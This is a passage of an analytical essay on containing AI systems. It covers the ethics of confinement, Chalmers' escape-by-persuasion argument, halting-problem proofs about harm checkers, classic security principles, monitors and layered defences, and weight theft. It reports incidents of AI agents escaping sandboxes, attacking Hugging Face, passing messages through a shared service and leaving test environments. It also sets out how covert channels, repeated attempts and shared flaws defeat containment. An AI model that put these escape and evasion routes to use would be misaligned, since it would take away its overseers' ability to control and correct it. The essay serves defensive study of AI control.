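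Suleyman also thinks that a system trained to believe it may be conscious and may have rights will be much harder, perhaps impossible, to control. He asks readers to imagine that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also believed humans had unfairly imprisoned them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) notes that he is objecting to a training choice, and that his objection does not depend on whether Claude has experiences.

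The worry about models believing they have rights is reasonable, because a model that thinks its confinement is unjust has one more possible reason to resist it. But the investigators traced the July attack mainly to agents trying to pass a test, so such a belief was evidently not necessary for the attack. A model might also cooperate more readily with people who seemed to take its interests into account. Researchers could study this by training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on material about its possible moral status, and comparing how often each tried to get around its limits.

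Even if Anthropic's caution is justified and some AI systems do have interests that matter, many limits would still be easy to defend. Societies restrict people when the danger to others is great enough, for example by quarantining travellers who may carry a serious disease, and nobody thinks a bank clerk is wronged by not having the vault key. Similarly, an agent without access to the shop's backups has not obviously lost anything it could care about. Permanently deleting a system would be harder to justify, but an unsure developer could stop the system and store its weights instead.

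Relying on alignment would not avoid the moral problem either, because alignment shapes the system's desires. If a system can be wronged, training it to want what its owners want may need at least as much justification as keeping it in a sandbox.

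## Whether a system more capable than its keepers can be contained

Even if confining an AI system is morally acceptable, it may become impossible once the system is more capable than its keepers. A well-known psychological argument is that such a system could talk its keepers into letting it out. Another argument is a mathematical proof about safety checks, though news coverage has tended to overstate what the proof shows.

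### A box that nothing leaves

The philosopher David Chalmers made the psychological argument in 2010. He imagined developers building advanced AI inside a simulated world, where it could act freely without affecting anything outside. He used the term "leakproof" for the ideal case, in which nothing would get out.

Chalmers saw that a leakproof simulated world would be pointless, because an AI that has no effect on people is no use to them. Even observing the AI lets some information out of the simulation, and that information affects the observers. The developers would also keep some way of giving the AI more access, because many of the benefits they hope for depend on it. Whether the AI gets out therefore depends on people it can influence. Chalmers thought that a system far more intelligent than any human would understand psychology well enough to get them to let it out.

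Refusing to talk to the AI would not solve the problem, because an AI that knew enough about people could predict how they would react to whatever they saw it do. The developers would have to stop information leaking in as well as out. Chalmers doubted they could, because the simulation's design would contain clues about its designers. Language models fail this requirement from the start, because they are trained largely on human writing.

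He concluded that people almost certainly could not confine a superintelligence that wanted to leave. He was more hopeful about earlier systems and still recommended building AI in virtual worlds, which would probably give developers some time to study it safely.

The claim that useful output influences people is hard to dispute, but the argument also requires that the AI could say something that would make its keepers release it, and that it could work out what to say. Intelligence alone guarantees neither, since a brilliant prisoner may find nothing that persuades a guard, and persuading a guard who has no key achieves little. In role-played games in the early 2000s, a person playing the AI sometimes persuaded another player to let it out, but this is weak evidence because there were few games and the conversations stayed private.

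### An oracle that only answers questions

Developers who need some output from an AI system could still keep that output to a minimum, for example by limiting the system to answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied this kind of system, called an oracle, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

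An oracle that can say less is safer but less useful. If it can only answer yes or no, twenty answers allow about a million combinations. A 500-word page allows about 10^1,500 possible texts, even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. One of those pages might persuade its reader to do something terrible, which a bare "yes" could hardly do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on the limits of AI control, suggested in 2012 that a confined AI should give only yes-or-no answers.

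A short answer to an important question can still do great harm. If health officials ask whether a new vaccine is safe and have no other evidence, a false "yes" could kill many people.

The officials would not have to trust the oracle if its answer were easier to check than to find. It takes some effort to work out which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Mathematical proofs written for a computer to check have the same advantage. Keepers who ask only questions of this kind don't need to be as clever as the oracle, but they have to give up many questions they would like to ask, such as how to end poverty, because the answers can't be checked so easily.

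### The halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a mathematical argument that does not depend on persuasion. It proves that no procedure can always tell whether a program will harm people, using a result that the mathematician Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

Turing's result concerns the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program answers the question if it finishes, but if it is still running after a year, it might finish tomorrow or never.

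Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code. The program would then run forever if the procedure predicted that it would finish, and finish if the procedure predicted that it wouldn't, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues get from there to harm in five steps:

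1. Assume that a procedure called Harm can take any program and input, and always say correctly whether running them will harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this part can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then carries out a command that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes on I, and never harms anyone if T runs for ever.
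4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem.
5. No procedure can solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, because it has to deal with a world of unlimited complexity. Deciding whether the machine is safe would then mean deciding whether any program it might run is safe.

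Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program obeys the rule "never open the safe" only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproved when he wrote in November 2026. The program passed every test he gave it, up to a million steps. These results are weak evidence of what it would eventually do, since mathematicians already knew of no exception below 4 × 10^18.

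### What the proof leaves open

The Max Planck Society, one of the institutions behind the 2021 paper, announced it under a much broader headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The researchers had become a little more careful. Their preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), called containment impossible in principle, while the published version makes that claim only about "total containment".

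The paper uses "total containment" in an unusual sense. It calls a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A computer that nobody ever switches on would fail this definition, because leaving it off also blocks harmless actions.

The proof therefore rules out a judge that is right about every program, but it allows a cautious judge that rejects any program it can't show to be harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is too pessimistic about the errors that matter most, because a cautious judge can reject every harmful program, though it will also reject some harmless ones.

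Pérez-Acle proves a version of this. A gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse. It may admit or refuse any other program. His example is eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

A cautious check can reject many safe machines. Pérez-Acle used a very simple list to screen every possible machine of a certain kind with three, four or five internal states. The list never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. More careful checks can settle most cases, at least for small programs. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. His checks correctly classified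 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe and left the rest undecided.

Programs that are hard to judge seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Among 2.2 million programs that Pérez-Acle generated at random, about 1.6% were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one he had identified. But an agent with a harmful aim would not write programs at random, and it could produce ones that no checker can classify. A cautious gatekeeper would refuse those programs. If the online shop ran only scripts that a sound checker had cleared, its coding agent could waste a lot of the shop's time but couldn't get a forbidden action approved.

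### Systems built to be checked

Developers can also choose what kind of program they have to judge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, the response argues, engineers need to understand only particular programs, which they can write to be predictable, and they could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary ones.

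No general method can determine whether any given machine will eventually stop, but people can still solve particular cases. In their 2021 paper, Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 tiny machines, with just five internal states each, that nobody had been able to prove would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the behaviour of every five-state machine, with a proof that a computer checked.

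*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from parts with proven properties, so that it always finishes running. An ordinary neural network already finishes each time it turns an input into an output, because it performs a fixed number of calculations. In principle, someone could then check its response to every possible input. But even for inputs of 125 characters, at eight bits each, there are about 10^301 possibilities, too many to ever check.

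Melo and colleagues think it would be more practical to have a second program judge each output and replace any it rejects with a safe default. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is then writing a judge that recognises bad outputs. An agent also involves more than a single pass through a network. The shop's agent, for example, calls its model repeatedly and writes and runs its own programs. The shop could limit how many steps the agent takes and how long its programs run, which would at least guarantee that everything stops.

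If programs have a time limit, their safety is decidable, because a checker can run each one for the full time and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must work for about as long as the limit itself. In the worst case, then, checking a program in advance is no quicker than running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

He also proves that a checker that is always right about programs using a given amount of memory needs roughly that much memory itself. This is probably the closest mathematical result to the claim that keepers can't be simpler than what they keep. But it applies only to checkers that are never wrong. A cautious checker, which rejects some safe programs, can be much smaller, and so can a mechanism that confines a program without judging it.

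Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues, however, that each of these remedies permanently gives up generality, speed or an exact guarantee. He also proves that no procedure can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. He thinks using a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because an AI able to audit a fully general system would be just as general and would need a supervisor too.

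He is right that the remedies have drawbacks, but a developer may be willing to accept them. The developer could treat each rewrite as a new program and refuse to run it until it passed a cautious check, and so would not have to predict whether the system would stay safe. This would slow the system's self-improvement, perhaps to a stop if the check rejected every worthwhile change. The argument about supervisors is a strong objection to a plan that relies on one general AI to understand another, but it has little force against a simple program that compares each requested action with a list of permitted ones.

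### Holding a system without predicting it

Physical limits on a system work even if no one can predict what it will do. A computer with no way to send signals can't pass on customer records, even if its programs otherwise would. In an interview with Yuan (2021), a reporter for the technology site Synced, Alfonseca asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It isn't, but prisons hold most of their inmates without knowing what each will do next.

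*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses related mathematics to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Even if so, it doesn't follow that people can't contain such a system, because something can be unpredictable and still be confined, like the balls in a lottery machine.

In the second step of their proof about harm, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a computation cut off from the outside world harms nobody. Since the theorem assumes perfect isolation, it can hardly prove that isolation must fail. But this is only an assumption in a mathematical model, so it isn't evidence that real isolation works.

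In another respect, the real problem is harder than the one in the proof, which treats harm as a single command that a monitor could recognise and block. Many actions that cause real harm are not so easy to recognise. The shop can stop its agent from deleting the backups, but it would struggle to list every change to its code or prices that might ruin the business.

### When being cleverer helps

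Even if containment is mathematically possible, an AI may be too capable for people to contain. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, sets out Yampolskiy's argument for this view premise by premise. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that to guarantee safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever made without any bugs and keep it that way for a century or more, while the AI kept improving and might rewrite itself. People could not recover from an existential disaster as they can from mistakes in cybersecurity.

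No known law of physics rules out a boundary that can contain a more capable system, so the comparison with perpetual motion, which physics does forbid, is misleading. The boundary also doesn't have to be as complex as the AI inside it. CSER points out that engineers have already proved that an operating system was implemented correctly, which is a much bigger job than proving the same of a small program that passes on approved messages.

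Yampolskiy's point about time is better. If a boundary has a 1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it has about a 63% chance of doing so within a century. To keep the risk over a century below 1%, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.01% or less. It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate such a low rate for a system that kept getting more capable.

Whether greater ability defeats a limit depends on what the limit relies on. If a door has a randomly chosen six-digit code and locks permanently after three wrong attempts, anyone who doesn't know the code has a three in a million chance of guessing it. This is also true of a superintelligence, provided that it has no other source of information about the code and the lock works. By contrast, if a guard has to judge whether a visitor is lying, a clever enough visitor will usually deceive the guard. Most limits on AI systems fall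 between these two cases.

| Limit | What has to stay true | Does it depend on outthinking the system? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reviews the agent's code | The employee understands what the code does | Yes |
| Another AI model watches for suspicious behaviour | The watcher recognises it | Yes |
| A software sandbox | The agent can't find a usable flaw in the software | Partly |
| Encryption, with the key kept elsewhere | The agent can't find a mathematical shortcut | Partly |
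| No network connection | The machine has no other way to send signals, and nobody connects it | Mostly not |
| A cap on computing power | The agent can't get the use of other computers | Mostly not |

A perfect software sandbox would hold any program, however capable. Real ones contain mistakes, so whether they hold often depends on how good the program is at finding them, and AI systems have become very good at this. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), by a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reviews that year's failures. Some of the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited were previously unknown, but the company had also left a published flaw unfixed for weeks. Better maintenance would have dealt with the published flaw. To deal with unknown flaws, defenders have to find them first or make the software simple enough to prove correct.

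Encryption is in a similar position. No system could feasibly guess a long random key, but most encryption also relies on the unproven assumption that there is no quicker method than guessing, and a very capable system might find one.

A cap on computing power is firmer, but a more capable system can do more with the same computer, so a cap that makes one model harmless may not do the same for its successor. The cap therefore has to get tighter as models improve, though their developers will want to loosen it.

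People can undo even the firmest limits, since someone can always plug in a cable, raise the cap or read out the code. Chalmers's argument then applies again, and the system's ability to influence people matters. Developers can make the limits much harder to undo through persuasion by ensuring that the people who read the system's output can't change them. But a system that gives excellent advice for years may persuade a whole company, even without deceiving anyone, that the limits are a waste of money.

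### How much more capable, and at what

A system can be more capable than its keepers at some tasks and less capable at others, and only some of those tasks would help it escape. Chess programs have been better than every human player for about two decades, but no one worries about containing them because skill at chess would not help them escape. The agents that got past OpenAI's boundaries in 2026 were worse than people at many other things but good at finding flaws in software. Containment may therefore become difficult well before a system exceeds its keepers at everything, or stay manageable for some time after a system exceeds them at most things.

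The remaining disagreement is about degree. Chalmers thought that confinement would probably work for a while on early systems but almost certainly fail against a superintelligence, while Kapoor and Narayanan think that control can keep pace with improving agents if companies invest enough in it. Both positions depend on estimates that the mathematics doesn't provide, namely how quickly AI will get better at finding flaws and influencing people, and how much usefulness developers will give up to keep the limits firm.

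The estimates matter less for some uses than for others. A developer could have a disconnected machine produce computer-checkable proofs for a week and then switch it off, which could be reasonably safe even if the machine were far more intelligent than anyone at the company. Giving the same system internet access and having it manage other agents for ten years would require a level of confidence in people and software that is not yet justified.

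## What containment requires from security engineering

An agent that repairs a live website needs code, servers and usually a network connection, so its owner can't just run it on a disconnected machine. The owner has to grant some access and block the rest. Security engineers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, when organisations began to share large computers and run programs that strangers had written. Slides for a Stanford computer security course now list AI agents among the untrusted code that people often need to run, alongside browser extensions and old email software.

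### Ideas from the 1970s

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Suppose a customer gives private financial records to a program that someone else wrote, so that it can calculate a tax bill. The customer wants the program to return the answer and leak nothing to anyone, including the programmer. Even if the program can't save files or send messages, it could hide information in the size of the invoice for its service. It could also signal to a second program by varying how busy it keeps the computer. Lampson called this last method a covert channel because the computer's load was never meant to carry information.

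One of his rules was that if a confined program calls another program, that program must be trustworthy or confined too. So if the shop's coding agent hands part of its job to a helper agent, the helper needs limits as well. The agent's code is the equivalent of the invoice, because a few thousand lines could conceal a customer list. The shop can't block this channel without refusing the agent's work, but it can give the agent invented customers to test with, so that there is no real list to conceal.

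The code an agent writes can also do harm after it leaves the sandbox, which no longer restricts it. A commenter on *Living Dangerously with Claude*, an article about letting coding agents work without asking permission, pointed out that someone will presumably give the finished code network access, often after little review.

A year before Lampson's note, James Anderson proposed the reference monitor as a way to enforce limits, in a planning study for the US Air Force. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. Programs must not be able to tamper with it, every attempt must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

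The scaffold, the software that carries out an agent's requests, is often a poor reference monitor, though it seems a natural choice. It may be a large program that changes every week. If the agent's commands run on the same machine with the same rights, the agent may be able to edit it. The scaffold also can check only the command that starts a script, not the hundreds of things the script then does. The shop would do better to put its checks in a small program on a separate machine, which holds the passwords and carries out only the requests on its list. Anthropic's agent for office workers partly follows this approach. Anthropic says two of the agent's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would survive even if the agent took full control inside it.

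*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles that engineers still use. The best known is least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access its task needs. An agent investigating a slow checkout page for an online shop needs to read the code and run tests, but it doesn't need access to the backups or the staff's email. It may need permission to change the database for ten minutes while it tests a new query, and the shop can withdraw that permission afterwards.

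Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access unless someone grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this because people make mistakes. If the shop lists the addresses its agent may not contact and forgets one, the agent can reach it and probably nobody will notice. Forgetting an address on a list of permitted ones makes a job fail, and somebody complains. A list of permissions can still allow more than it appears to. Anthropic used to think of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations, and now thinks of each entry as permission for the agent to do everything it can at that address.

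The third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every resource. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, argues that for agents the check must cover more than which service the agent may use. Its example is a consumer's AI agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while trying to book a gym class in August 2026. The agent had legitimate access to the booking system, so no sandbox would have stopped it. The system should have checked whose reservation it was. Similarly, permission to "issue refunds" is much broader than permission to refund one customer's order up to £50.

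Some of Saltzer and Schroeder's less famous principles are still just as useful. They wanted users to share as few mechanisms as possible, since anything shared can carry information between them. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a shared internal service as a message board. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. This matters more when the AI being contained may have read the sandbox's documentation during training. Openness also helps customers, and Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

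### The agent as an insider

An agent starts inside a company's systems with a valid login, as a dishonest employee would. CoSAI recommends treating every agent as an insider threat, using "insider" to describe the agent's access and abilities, whatever its intentions. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, makes the same comparison on behalf of Microsoft, which sells products for managing agents.

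To guard against dishonest employees, companies restrict who can see what, split sensitive jobs between people, keep records that the person concerned can't edit, and close accounts promptly when someone leaves. All of these measures apply to AI agents, but some of the assumptions behind the measures don't hold in their case.

An employee who steals the customer list risks losing their job and perhaps going to prison, and this risk probably deters many people whom honesty alone wouldn't stop. A model has no career or freedom to lose. Its developer could retrain or delete it, and a system with a long-term aim might want to avoid that, but the threat gives it as much reason to hide its behaviour as to improve it.

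Agents also work faster than the people who check on them. According to CoSAI, the attack on Hugging Face involved 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. A security team that read each day's log the next morning would have been almost 4,000 actions behind.

A bank that requires two employees to open its vault assumes that they are unlikely to both be dishonest. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of requirement separation of privilege. If one copy of a model writes code and another copy approves it, any fault in the model's aims is present in both, so the second copy's approval adds little protection. A model from another developer would be a better check, and an employee who understands the code would be better still.

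In other ways, an agent is easier to contain than a person. The organization running it can record every command it gives, rerun it from the same starting point to see whether it behaves the same way, and cut off its access at any time without a disciplinary process. The organization can also erase the agent's notes between jobs, whereas an employee remembers what they learned. These advantages help only if the organization uses them, and letting an agent keep notes from one job to the next gives up some of them.

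### Supervising an agent and limiting it

Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do. Supervision can leave the agent with wide access, but unlike a limit, it depends on someone or something recognising a bad action in time.

Asking a person to approve each action is the simplest form of supervision. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of requests, but most of the requests were probably harmless, so the rate does not prove that users were careless. Their fading attention is more worrying. Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted it more often when it went off course. Anthropic expects it to become harder to spot agents going off course as they write more ambitious commands and work in groups. Asking for approval every few minutes also violates another of Saltzer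 and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, which says protection must be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly.

Software can do the reviewing instead, which avoids lapses caused by boredom. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for its coding agent stops roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen. Overeager agents mostly don't try to hide what they are doing, but an agent with a harmful aim might, so the reviewer could stop a smaller share of its actions.

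Automatic reviewers also raise false alarms, which bring back the problem of human attention. Suppose a monitor examines 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The security team then receives about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. People who have dismissed a hundred false alarms are likely to dismiss the next alarm too, even if it is real. Alderson's *AI safety vs security* quotes Anthropic's admission that its reviewers sometimes dismissed training environments its monitors had flagged, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

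Anthropic puts its defences in three places: the environment where the agent runs, the model itself, and the outside content the agent can read. It relies on the environment for hard boundaries, and says that defences in the model affect only what the agent tends to do. But the model defences include both training, which is alignment, and separate filters, which are containment. Scanning outside content helps against hijackers but not against a harmful goal the agent already has.

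A popular rule for agents has the same weakness. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three powers: processing untrusted material, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things outside its own environment. This is sensible against hijacking, because an agent that reads nothing untrusted is hard to hijack. But an agent with the other two powers can read the customer list and send it somewhere, and an agent with harmful goals of its own could do so without a planted instruction. An organization worried about such goals should be most careful about combining access to sensitive systems with the power to make outside changes.

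### Working out the blast radius

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it thought the model's blast radius was too large. An ordinary company can start estimating an agent's blast radius by listing everything the agent can reach directly, then adding whatever those things can reach, and repeating this until the list stops growing.

Suppose the shop's agent has no password for the customer database, but it can submit code to a build server that can publish to the live website, and the website has the database password. If nobody reviews the code before it is published, the agent can get the website to read or delete every customer record. The database is therefore in the agent's blast radius, even though a list of the agent's own permissions would not include it.

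The shop could fix this either by having an employee approve each release or by giving the website a database account that can look up only one customer at a time and can't delete anything. CoSAI applies a similar idea to agents that delegate. A helper agent should have its own identity and no more authority than the agent that created it. If a system along the way can't enforce the narrower authority, the request should fail.

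Shortening the time an agent can misuse its access also limits the damage. If the agent can refund at most £500 a day and someone checks the refunds every Friday, a week of undetected fraud costs up to £3,500. Checking daily cuts this to £500 without restricting what the agent can do. Passwords that expire after an hour also help, because a stolen one soon stops working. CoSAI says that a fixed database password and a reusable network key made the damage at Hugging Face worse. It recommends issuing credentials for one task and cancelling them when the task ends.

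### Why layers help less than they seem to

Any single limit can fail, so engineers use several, an approach called defence in depth. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommended it for AI developers in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, borrowing the US nuclear regulator's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

Adding layers of defense can make it much less likely that all of them fail at once. Suppose a sandbox and a network filter each fail once in 100 times when an agent tests them. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. A third independent layer with the same failure rate would reduce this to once in a million.

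Failures in real systems are rarely independent. Engineers who study nuclear plants ran into this problem with backup equipment, because a flood that stops one pump may well stop the spare pump next to it. In the 1970s Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to allow for it, known as the beta-factor model. It assumes that some fraction of each component's failures, called beta, have a shared cause that disables all the components at once. If each of two layers fails with probability p, then

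chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1% and beta at 10%, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.00008, so both layers fail about once in 1,000 times, ten times as often as in the simple calculation. A third layer with the same shared cause reduces only the small second term, so the combined risk falls only from about 0.00108 to 0.00100. The shop would reduce the risk far more by making its two layers less alike. If beta fell to 1%, both would fail about once in 5,000 times.

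Two layers of containment can share a cause of failure in many ordinary ways. Both may run on the same operating system, or one administrator's password may control both. One engineer may have configured both and made the same mistake in each. If an organization uses one model as its agent and a closely related model as its monitor, the two may have the same blind spots, and perhaps the same goals.

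The model also treats failures as accidents, but an agent with a harmful aim might look for a weakness common to both layers, and might wait until one of them is switched off for maintenance. A beta estimated from ordinary faults is therefore probably too low for containing such an agent. Nobody has good data on the right value for AI agents, and 10% is only an illustration.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. A filter that misses one attempt in 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance of missing at least one of 100 independent attempts, and about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of missing at least one of 1,000. Similarly, Anthropic reports that in one set of prompt injection tests, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time at the first attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker could adapt.

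The measured figure is lower than 9.5%, possibly because repeated attempts on the same well-defended target tend to fail for the same reason. Shared causes of failure weaken a stack of layers, but they can make a long run of attempts less dangerous than the formula for independent attempts implies. Anyone using either formula needs to consider what causes the failures share. The shop can also limit the number of attempts. If it suspends the agent after a blocked action until someone has investigated, the agent gets one attempt instead of the 1,000 it might have had.

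Containment has to make failed attempts to breach it visible, because if it blocks them silently, operators get no warning before one succeeds. CoSAI calls for containment that "fails loudly", with an alert whenever an agent meets an unexpected refusal or tries to change the settings of its own sandbox.

### Ordinary sandboxes and stronger ones

Several security specialists doubt that the sandboxes companies normally use can contain the best agents. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that "it won't work" and cites a test by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found an off-the-shelf virtual machine inadequate against an agent skilled at hacking. Green thinks the known incidents may be only a small fraction of the total and notes that agents were still escaping from sandboxes in late September.

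The Trail of Bits test raises concerns mainly about general-purpose virtual machines, which contain many features that an agent doesn't need and may be able to exploit. In another result from the firm's report, quoted by a reader of Schneier's post, the agent attacked a virtual machine designed to be small and secure. It crashed the computer but did not get out, though the tester thought it might have with more time. This fits Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse. Anthropic has noticed something similar in its own products, where widely used isolation software has held up well and the weakest parts have been those the company built itself.

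Some researchers would design new hardware for containment. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, for AI models that could threaten humanity. They worry that a rogue model might study the hypervisor or the chips underneath it and use what it learned to subvert them later. They would therefore design the software and hardware together and add physical fail-safes, such as machinery that disconnects network cables. This is only a proposal, and the special hardware would make it expensive, but disconnecting a cable is one of the few safeguards that would not fail for the same reasons as the software.

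Better use of existing tools would still help a lot. The security researcher Joshua Saxe told ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that basic, known practices would have stopped the 2026 incidents. He limited the claim to AI's abilities at the time, "or maybe three months ago", which is sensible because those abilities are improving quickly.

OpenAI's technical changes after the Hugging Face attack are consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. In July, a single internal service stood between the agents and the internet. OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that compromising one task or supporting service does not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. An agent would therefore have to get past at least two barriers, although the beta-factor calculation applies here too, and two barriers with the same flaw would protect no better than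 one.

OpenAI is also building more isolated sandboxes for tasks that run model-written code, and continuously using its own models to attack its boundaries in simulation. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. These measures did not prevent the September escape, so either they were not yet in force everywhere or they were not enough. In August, OpenAI had said that some of its research systems still needed upgrades.

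Simple tests can find some weaknesses before an agent does. CoSAI recommends checking before every run that the sandbox enforces its rules, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside and confirming that the attempt fails. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* gives the same advice in a heading, "Exercise the rule, not its presence". Such a check would probably have revealed the connection that Anthropic's staff did not know about when their models attacked three real organisations, but it would not have found the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

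### Protecting the weights

Containment fails worst when a copy of a model's weights is stolen or escapes, because none of these limits apply to that copy. The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how AI companies could prevent such theft. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and staff from AI companies, and defined five levels of security by the attackers each should withstand.

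| Level | Attackers | Approximate size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
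| 5 | The most capable of those agencies, pursuing a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

At the lower levels, companies mostly need to do ordinary security well. Level 3 requires them to reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights directly. RAND says this is feasible because most uses of a model need only its answers. A company can keep the weights behind an interface that accepts questions and returns text but offers no way to copy the files. At the higher levels, companies need specialised hardware, stricter physical security and much more isolation. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 out of reach and expected it to take years of work, with help from governments.

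The size of a model's files helps defenders. RAND estimated that the largest models took up terabytes. If a company allows only one megabyte a second to leave the servers that hold a two-terabyte model, copying the model out would take about 23 days, which gives monitoring a reasonable chance of detecting it. The same limit would do little to protect a password or a short description of how the model works.

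RAND was writing about human thieves, and the budgets in its table may already be out of date. In 2024, only a state or a very large company could afford the labour of 100 specialists. Agents are making skilled attacks cheaper, even though the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face were less capable than 700 specialists. A criminal gang may soon be able to mount an attack that RAND would have expected only from a state. A model trying to copy its own weights would also start as an insider, with some knowledge of the technology that protects them.

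Developers do not seem to have reached the upper levels. When Anthropic strengthened its weight protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the most determined state attackers. CoSAI reports that the company's July 2026 safety roadmap still had goals of limiting outgoing connections to approved addresses and preventing staff from accidentally exposing systems to the internet. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was adding controls on access to its weights. These measures are fairly basic by the standards of RAND's levels 4 and 5. At least some dangerous tests take place well away from the weights, which is reassuring. When Mythos Preview got out of a test environment in early 2026, it was on a computer separate from the system that held the weights.

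### What isolation costs

The most obvious drawback of containment is that it makes agents less useful. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security industry is looking beyond traditional sandboxes for ways to control agents without making them less useful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called for "contained systems" whose limits people can test. But Sophos acknowledges that customers most want an agent that can read their data, understand outside material and take action, the combination that the Rule of Two forbids.

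Containment also slows work down. A 20-minute job takes the shop's agent 80 minutes if it has to wait 15 minutes for each of four approvals. OpenAI says its changes after July required substantial engineering effort and caused significant cost and delay to its research. Some of its projects had to wait for upgrades before restarting.

A firm boundary can also save time. Anthropic's sandbox removed most of its coding agent's requests for approval. The shop might get more done with an agent that has narrow access and needs no approvals than with one that has wide access and needs an employee to keep clicking "allow".

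Strict containment can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran its whole agent for office workers inside a virtual machine, where nothing outside could grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. To make it more reliable for users, the company gave up part of this stricter design, moving the part that runs the agent outside the virtual machine and keeping the agent's commands inside. It says the effect on security was minimal.

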